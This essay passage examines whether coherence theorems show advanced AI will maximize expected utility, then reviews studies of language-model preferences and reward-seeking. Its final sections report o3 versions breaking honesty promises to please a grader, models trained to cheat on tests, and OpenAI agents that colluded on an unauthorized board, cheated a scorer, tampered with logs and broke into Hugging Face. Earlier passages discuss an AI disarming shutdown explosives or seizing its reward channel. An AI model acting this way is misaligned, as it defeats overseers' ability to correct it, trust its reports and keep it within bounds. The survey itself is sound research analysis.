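A version of the Allais case extends the argument to probabilities. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky adds a coin and a switch. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million if the switch is at A, and gives a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B to a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so these people pay a cent to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, A now offers a certain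 $1 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back, which leaves them two cents poorer than if they had never moved it.

Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't see an advanced AI running in circles like this, it will by default look to us roughly like an expected utility maximizer. He calls this an interim answer, grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, and describes his examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

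Fallenstein wasn't fully convinced by money pumps, since an agent might break the rules only where nobody could take advantage of it. *Why you must maximize expected utility* therefore starts from the idea that an agent steers the future in a consistent direction. If you want to save as many lives as possible, it is doubtful that the better plan at 12:01 could depend on whether you had a chance to choose at 11:59. This argument doesn't need an exploiter, but it describes what an agent with a consistent direction would be like and leaves open whether a capable AI would have such a direction.

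### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah objected in 2018 that everything acts as if it had a utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to any history in which it does exactly what it would have done anyway, and 0 to all others. So if all we know about an AI is that it maximizes some utility function over histories, we can't predict anything it will do.

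The same trick can make the agent in the money pump look rational, since it may simply like having gone round the circle. Katja Grace gives an example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A traveller pays an airline to fly out and pays again to fly home, ends up where they began, and doesn't feel exploited. The traveller looks irrational if utility functions may rank only momentary states of the world, but nobody looks irrational if they may rank whole histories.

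As a sanity check, Shah also considered a world without chance, where the AI can predict everything. The usual arguments that AI is dangerous should work just as well there. But in that world the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies almost nothing except that the AI's preferences are transitive, and it would be very odd if transitivity were enough to show that an AI will take over. Shah still thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he argues that the theorem doesn't show this.

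One defender of the argument replied that training would remove the strange utility functions, because developers grade their systems on later outcomes and a system that ran in circles would get low grades. The defender thought this explained how OpenAI's agents were able to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, since agents with arbitrary, circular preferences would have been too disorganized to do it. Another participant accepted the point about training but noted that it supplies a missing premise. The argument supports conclusions about seeking power only if there is a reason to think the agent cares about outcomes.

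That seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it changes where the evidence has to come from.

The prediction of the AI's behaviour now rests on a claim about what training rewards, which people can check by studying trained systems. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that an entity is under no pressure to be consistent unless it has preferences that its own choices could thwart.

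### What the theorems prove

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step. A strategy is "dominated" if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety often claim that theorems show an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that shows this.

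| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage | Agents that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | Neither theorem mentions dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
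| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

It is easy to build a Dutch book against someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. A bookmaker can offer them 0.8 of an apple if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. This guaranteed loss is a good reason to fix their probabilities, but it has no bearing on whether they have a preference between every two outcomes.

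Completeness is the axiom in dispute. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even if choosing the egg means losing a dollar. It might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap back, ending up with the same egg and a dollar less. To avoid this, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. An agent with this policy keeps the album, and since it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album, it never has to act against its preferences.

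Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, objected to this in the comments. He said that an agent holding the album has no reason to rule out A− just because A was available earlier. Thornley answered, much as in the later shutdown proposal, that the question is how an AI will behave, whether or not philosophers call it rational.

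Another commenter asked whether the policy makes the agent's preferences complete in practice, because every option it turns down restricts its later choices. Thornley's rough answer was yes, but only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. So the policy shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without being an expected utility maximizer from the start, though not that training would produce such an agent.

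### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

Even if any violation of the axioms could lead to a sure loss, an AI might not bother to remove every violation. Bales divides the argument into three claims: that violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict its behavior. He rejects all three, the last for the same reason as Shah.

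The first fails for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and pay just as much if the risk were 1 percent, 0.1 percent, or any smaller positive number. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

Bales uses company boards as a counterexample to the second claim. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards are therefore open to money pumps, yet companies that face fierce competition still decide by majority vote. Either money pumps are rare in practice or voting has advantages that outweigh them.

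Bales thinks the same may be true of AI. Someone can exploit an inconsistency only if they know about it and have something to offer. A swindler who can't use a money pump can still lie or make threats. Removing every inconsistency also takes computation that could be used for other things, such as understanding the stock market. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a successor without them. If it prefers C to A, it doesn't want to build a successor that will pay to swap C for A. This is a problem for Omohundro's forecast that self-improving AI will remove the inconsistencies in its own preferences.

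Bales argues that a weaker claim survives, namely that development will push AI towards behaving more like an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. A commenter on Thornley's post says the standard prediction was only that AIs would be coherent enough that "we can't rely on incoherence in order to shut them down", not that they would be perfectly coherent. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how coherent a given AI will be, and no theorem establishes that.

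### Agents made of subagents

In 2019, Wentworth described an agent that resists money pumps without having a single utility function. It works like a committee whose members each have their own utility function, and it makes a trade only if no member objects. If one member counts apples and the other counts bananas, no series of trades can leave the committee with less fruit, because at least one member would veto a step along the way. But the committee has no fixed exchange rate between apples and bananas, so no single utility function represents its preferences.

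Thornley noticed that the committee can miss out on gains. Suppose it holds two apples and a banana, and could trade them for one apple and three bananas, then trade those for three apples and a banana. The two trades together would gain it an apple, but the member who counts apples vetoes the first because it loses one. The committee can avoid this by judging whole sequences of trades instead of single trades, and rejecting any sequence if another would be better for some member and worse for none.

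Wentworth himself later argued that such committees are under pressure to merge. Suppose one of two offers will turn up, with equal probability. Under the first, one member gains 3 units of utility and the other loses 1, while the second does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee turns down either offer and nobody gains. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. With that deal, the committee acts as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities. How far committees merge depends on whether their members can foresee the offers and keep to their deals. The committee therefore remains a counterexample to the claim that resisting exploitation requires one utility function, though perhaps an unstable one.

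### Ngo and Yudkowsky on expected utility

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how far to rely on the theory. Ngo asked whether its successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky said the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because people whom evolution had trained to run around the savanna also went to the Moon.

Ngo wanted successful predictions made in advance using expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that most of the theory's predictions are too familiar to impress anyone. For example, people want some things more than others and think some outcomes likelier than others, and someone who wants money but is blocked by a regulation will look for a way around it. Ngo answered that people easily overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits data they already have. He argued that if expected utility is as deep as Yudkowsky thinks,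 it should have led to an unexpected insight.

Yudkowsky did forecast that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems would attach weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible paths through time, and by default would roughly multiply the two when dividing resources between conflicting plans. This is a stronger claim than the one in his 2017 essay, where the hospital administrator needs no price in mind. The network would use its weights on outcomes and paths to make decisions, even if no one could read them off as a formula. On this point the critics are right that Yudkowsky was committed to more than a modeling convenience.

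Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in written comments, reproduced in the log of a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating expected utility like Newton's theory of gravity, when it is more like calculus or probability theory. Calculus doesn't predict a planet's motion by itself, so he thought the proper question was how we know that a particular thing in the world resembles the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was defined well enough to yield predictions at all, and that he asked for advance predictions to tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor.

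Yudkowsky's distinction is a good one, but he still has the harder task of showing that advanced AI will fit the expected utility model. If expected utility is a mathematical tool, its elegance is not evidence that advanced AI will fit it.

Elsewhere, Ngo called utility functions a bad abstraction for reasoning about artificial general intelligence, comparing them to characters' health points in video games. Another participant imagined a proof that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as if each patient had health points, and thought this would be a huge advance. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors set priorities, but said it wouldn't help anyone build an artificial liver, because an engineer would learn nothing about cells or metabolism from the goal of maximizing health points. He thought that understanding an AI's goals similarly requires studying its concepts and desires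 and the roles they play in its thinking.

### An assumption nobody tracked

Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on these problems at MIRI, made the most radical criticism. In a 2022 comment (cited by Bales) on the LessWrong post "Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers?", he called expected utility maximization a mistake. He meant a mistake in the theory, which is a stronger claim than that humans don't have utility functions.

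Garrabrant objected to the step in Yudkowsky's coin-and-switch example where the coin lands tails. Yudkowsky assumes that the agent then considers only the worlds in which it landed tails. An updateless agent, like the one that pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging, doesn't do this. It pays a cent to move the switch to B because it likes that policy best before the toss, and it sticks to the policy afterward. It never pays the second cent, so its Allais preferences don't make it pay twice to end up where it started. As far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about the worlds its observations have ruled out. He believed that agents that are stable under self-modification keep caring about those worlds. If so, the arguments don't apply to the agents MIRI most wanted to understand.

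Garrabrant thought that the discovery of updateless reasoning should have made people reconsider utility theory, but that people missed this. He wrote that because the theory is so simple and looks so obviously correct, it "ended up being assumed all over the place, without tracking the dependency".

Others in the thread pointed out that updateless decision theory is itself usually stated in terms of expected utility, as it still is in Demski and colleagues' 2025 work on tiling. Garrabrant replied that its inventors hadn't followed their own idea through. One could instead give the agent any ranking of gambles and let it choose the policy that leads to the gamble it ranks highest. Vladimir Nesov objected that an agent that chooses a policy only once has no other choices to be consistent with, and that a decision theory still needs some notion of coherence. He thought both approaches were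 incomplete, so neither could refute the other. Garrabrant also accepted that rational agents may have utility functions, and denied only that they must have them.

His comment suggests a third possibility besides convenience and commitment. A researcher adopts a utility function because it makes a problem tractable. Others build on the result, and eventually people reason about "the AI's utility function" without remembering that it was a choice or asking what would change without it. This can happen even if nobody argued for the assumption or would say they believe it when asked. Another commenter in the thread blamed the lack of good formal models of goal-directed systems weaker than expected utility maximization. Thornley's findings also fit this account, because many writers cited theorems for over a decade without checking what they prove.

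It fits the formal papers less well, because MIRI's 2015 papers on shutdown and on smarter successors both questioned utility maximization. People who took the conclusions from such papers into informal arguments about what AI will do are the most likely to have lost track of it.

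## When do results about an ideal maximizer carry over to real AI systems?

A theorem that assumes a utility function may still be informative about an AI that lacks one, but we need to check which assumptions its conclusion requires. How strict that check should be depends on the theory's purpose. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth uses ideal agents as models for predicting what superintelligent AI would do, while other researchers hope to implement theirs. A design is useless if nobody can ever build it, but a model that can't be built, such as AIXI, can still predict correctly if it resembles the real system in the respects that matter.

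Wyeth picks the model to suit the situation. He thinks AIXI, which is uncertain about its environment but has unlimited computation, is roughly the right model for an agent much smarter than anything it deals with. For agents of similar intelligence that reason about one another, Wyeth prefers models built on reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let such agents predict each other without an endless regress. Wyeth isn't sure that any single theory of agency fits every case.

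### From exact code to loose analogy

A commenter on Wyeth's post sees a spectrum between implementation and modeling, with roughly four levels:

1. People prove theorems about the exact algorithm that the AI runs, perhaps with formal verification of the code itself.
2. The theorems or conjectures are about an algorithm that is feasible in theory but impractical. The AI's code is conceptually very close to it, and there are good arguments that the differences don't affect safety.
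3. The ideal algorithm inspired the real one, but heuristics do much of the work. There is some reason to hope that they leave the safety properties intact.
4. The ideal is completely infeasible and bears little direct resemblance to the AI's algorithm, but there is still some reason to expect the AI to have similar properties.

The commenter's example for level 3 is Q-learning and DQN, two reinforcement learning methods. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, and under suitable conditions the estimates provably converge to the correct values. DQN replaces the table with a neural network, where correcting one estimate also shifts the estimates for other situations. The proof therefore no longer applies, although the method often works.

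The commenter gives AIXI as an example of level 4. The rough approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man is related to AIXI at about level 3, because it replaces ideal prediction and planning with practical substitutes.

The 2013 tiling agents also belong at level 4, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deny that a real self-modifying AI would be their formalism scaled up. But a formalism's level depends on which real system one has in mind. If someone wrote a small program that searches for proofs and fills in two registers, the theorems would be about its exact code, though that program would not be an advanced AI.

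Utility indifference is the clearest example. If a program contains an explicit utility function and actually maximizes its expected value (level 1), Armstrong's correction is an edit to the code, and the theorem describes the edited program. A language model has no such function to edit, so the theorem is at best a loose analogy in that case.

Even with a utility function to edit, the correction has to be accurate. Suppose someone slightly misestimates the averages, and the corrected AI still assigns 0.1 less utility to worlds in which the explosives go off than to worlds in which they fail. If the explosives work 99 percent of the time, disarming them raises the AI's expected utility by 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1. That incentive is small, but the AI will act on it if disarming the explosives lowers its expected utility by less than that amount in other ways.

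The commenter also proposes judging results by how strong the evidence for the formal statements is and how well justified the model's assumptions are. The results on AIXI, tiling and indifference do well on the first measure, since most have proofs. On the second, the commenter warns against assuming away the core of the problem. Demski and colleagues' tiling theorem is open to this criticism because it assumes much of the trust it is supposed to explain.

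For safety, the commenter wants to be as close to level 1 as possible. Another participant thought it unrealistic to do better than level 3 or 4. One way to do better would be to prove something about how a system uses an opaque component, without proving anything about the component itself. In the tiling example, the two registers have to sum to 8 and multiply to 12. A neural network could propose the numbers, and a short program could check them before writing them to the registers. If the network proposes 3 and 5, which multiply to 15, the program leaves the registers alone. This guarantee holds whatever goes on inside the network, and it doesn't involve a utility function. It is easy to get only because sums and products are easy to check. Nobody knows how to write a similar check for whether a plan is good for people.

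### Why it is easier to show that a plan fails

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why a safety plan won't work, but not to conclude that one will. A superintelligent agent searches very hard for whatever scores best, so a target that is almost right may not be good enough. Concluding that a plan works requires knowing that the model stays accurate as the agent becomes vastly more intelligent, so Wyeth likes models such as AIXI, which have already "taken the limit" of increasing intelligence, even though they leave out how the agent got there.

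The asymmetry also has a logical reason. A claim that a plan is safe covers every agent the plan might produce, so one unsafe agent refutes it. Take the plan of rewarding an AI whenever it does something good. AIXI is one agent this plan could produce, and it would seize the reward channel. Anyone who defends the plan has to name a feature that real systems have and AIXI lacks.

A trained network may differ from AIXI in a way that matters here, since it need not represent reward at all. The argument about AIXI shows that the plan can fail, but we would need further evidence to conclude that it will.

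The Löbian obstacle is a clearer test of the asymmetry because it shows that negative results don't always carry over to real AI systems. It prevents an agent from trusting its successors only if the agent requires proof, and an agent that reasons with probabilities avoids it.

Arguments that a plan will fail depend on their assumptions just as much as arguments that it will succeed. If an argument rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 90 percent chance of holding in the real system, the chance that all five hold is about 59 percent. When one of them doesn't hold, an argument for success no longer guarantees anything, but designers can still learn from an argument for failure which feature their plan depends on. It is also worse to wrongly trust a plan, which could be disastrous, than to wrongly reject one and waste a good idea.

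A negative result carries over to more AI systems if it assumes less. Thornley's First Theorem covers agents with incomplete preferences, so it can still apply to an AI that has no utility function. The impossibility results about shutdown payoffs in the 2015 corrigibility paper assume a maximizer with a particular combination of two utility functions, so we can infer much less from them about an AI built in some other way.

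One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post was more hopeful about positive results. An AI that knows its utility function is imperfect could try to improve it, and could also find and repair the flaws in its makers' theory. If it started out close enough to what people want, it might converge on the right goal. Wyeth doubted that this immediately solves the problem. The participant agreed that a lot depends on how close the AI has to start, which nobody has worked out.

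### Dewey's estimate in 2017

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, so it had a practical reason to ask whether MIRI's theory would apply to real systems. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. Dewey agreed with MIRI on many points, including that AIXI is an unsatisfying description of how an AI should reason and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But Dewey gave only a 10 percent chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI.

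The estimate came in stages. Dewey put the chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI at perhaps 25 percent, for several reasons:

- Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one.
- Researchers who tried to describe modern machine learning in this way had generally not learned much from it. One might be able to describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and still not understand how the network works or how it might fail.
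- The theory might demand too much computation, and practical approximations might lose the properties that made it attractive.

Few AI researchers supported the work, either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review papers by MIRI, and the reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. MIRI's work on decision theory also had few advocates among philosophers, but Dewey thought it was good and attributed the lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication. Dewey doubted that these factors fully explained the AI researchers' lack of interest, and counted that lack of interest as evidence against the research. With both concerns included, the estimate was about 20 percent, assuming people did little other alignment research.

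Dewey lowered the estimate to 10 percent after considering the alternatives, and was about 75 percent confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. Even so, Dewey wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of MIRI's work, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combines ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as favouring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possible moves. He also wrote that he didn't expect a general AI's code to need a literal proof of safety before it was worth running, so he was not asking for theorems at level 1. He expected basic theory to help designers with many kinds of failure, as Bayesian reasoning helps people who work on machine learning.

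Much of Dewey's 25 percent estimate came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the machine learning of 2017. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, so by Dewey's reasoning the estimate should now be lower. Dewey's preferred alternative matches current practice better, though not fully. Developers train language models on human writing and feedback, but also against automatic graders, which reward a result whether or not a person would approve of the reasoning behind it.

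Rohin Shah had similar doubts. Shah wouldn't have been surprised if the first powerful AI systems looked unlike the good reasoners that MIRI studied, and thought people might build them before the theory was ready. Shah's examples were AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Ordinary machine learning explains both much better than updateless decision theory or logical induction does. Someone answered that probability theory and game theory help people understand how to build such systems, so a successful theory of embedded agents might one day do the same. Shah agreed that this would prove the doubts wrong, but didn't expect it to happen if powerful AI came soon. Shah thought theory might still be needed for AI far beyond human level, and that the first powerful systems could help develop it.

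### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Experiments can now test whether trained systems meet the theory's assumptions, but they can't settle what a paper was meant to claim. A footnote in the 2013 tiling draft disclaims any forecast that real AI would work like its formalism, while Omohundro did make a forecast. Both facts would stand whether language models turned out to be perfect expected utility maximizers or to have no stable preferences at all.

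The best-known positive result comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

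To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the answers, and the researchers check them against answers that the search hasn't used.

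As models became larger, the fit improved and preference cycles became rarer. Random answers would produce cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles. The utility of a 50 percent chance of $100 should lie halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing, and larger models came closer to this. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

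These are as-if utility functions, because researchers fitted them from outside the models. A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could also predict the utilities, and in larger models it was almost as accurate as the direct fit. This shows that the network contains this information, but not that it uses the information to make choices.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, notes that forcing a choice gets answers from models that would otherwise claim to be neutral, but that these answers can change with the format or wording of the question.

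A fitted utility function may also fail to extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned outcomes from the 2025 study into ladders of seven versions each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of the outcome to that alternative. The researchers compared 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives and asked each question 20 times. A ladder passes against an alternative if the model never picks a better version less often than a worse one. For example, it fails if the model picks the fourth version 50 percent of the time and the fifth 48 percent.

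Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of the comparisons passed. The models knew which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions from the same ladder about 97 percent of the time. Nor did coherence rise steadily with size. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
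| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason helped all three, but the middle-sized model did best in both columns.

The test is very strict in that, with 20 trials per question, one changed answer can make a ladder fail. But it is lenient towards a model that ignores the improvements altogether, which would pass because it would never choose an improved outcome less often. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent, and its average curves were notably flat. Most models did choose outcomes more often as their quality rose, just not at every step. So Ajayi and colleagues allow that a utility function may roughly summarize a model's choices, but not that it describes them exactly.

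*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and work by several other groups examine behaviour instead of stated choices. Behaviour matters more for the theory because AIXI acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks higher, rather than only ranking them when asked.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work when it serves an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which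 is indistinguishable from chance.

The models were able to do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort. They also did worse than usual when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the prize. A model might still have doubted that the sponsor was real, and a utility maximizer that doesn't believe in the prize has no reason to work for it. But Zhou and Ackerman show that one can fit an accurate utility function to a model's answers and still learn little about what the model will work for.

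Games produce a similar gap. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models without a special persona seemed to give more weight to other people and the environment when researchers asked about their preferences than when they played games. There, they favoured their own payoff more than their earlier answers predicted. As is generally true, a choice that doesn't fit a model's apparent preferences may come from different preferences or from a mistake, and the study's data don't uniquely separate the two.

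Language models' judgments about other people's preferences can also be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, a fair payment for swapping them should be $10. The models' answers departed from such rules enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. This isn't evidence about the models' own preferences, but it matters to anyone who plans to build an agent that relies on a language model to supply the user's utility function.

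### Do trained models pursue reward?

It is hard to tell from the behaviour of a model trained with rewards whether it aims for reward. If a grader rewards honest answers, a model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to please the grader will give the same answers.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows the grader's preferences or users' preferences. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies write in the style they learned the grader prefers, the researchers call the model reward-seeking.

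An earlier version of the test, which described only one party's preference, didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents about an imaginary EU law that required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Putting two parties in direct conflict removes this ambiguity. In a check on short Python tasks with three models, each trained to please a known party, the new version identified the right party every time.

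They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different points in reinforcement learning. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, became more than twice as sensitive to the grader after the researchers trained it to cheat on tests.

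This is good evidence that training on rewards can produce models that represent the grader and act on what they predict it will reward. Højmark and colleagues also describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that the representation affects what the model does, which no one has shown for the utilities in the 2025 study.

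A reward-seeker in this sense is still very different from AIXI. The definition covers models that care about reward for its own sake and models that want approval only to protect some other goal. It also covers models that seek reward when writing code but not in ordinary conversation, whereas AIXI maximizes reward everywhere. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Some models also recognize such tests. GPT-5.5, for instance, interpreted the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, which may be what a reward-seeker would do if it thought somebody was grading its loyalty.

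The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what an interest in scoring can look like outside such a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in separate sandboxes, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that they had a universal method of cheating within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

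According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents joined the attack, and the investigators concluded that the motive was to understand how the scorer worked. AIXI would also try to learn this, because it has to predict what determines its reward before it can control it. But an agent trying only to finish its assigned task might study the scorer too, if it equated finishing with getting a passing score. The investigators also had to infer the motive from transcripts, and 7 percent of those they examined were spoofed.
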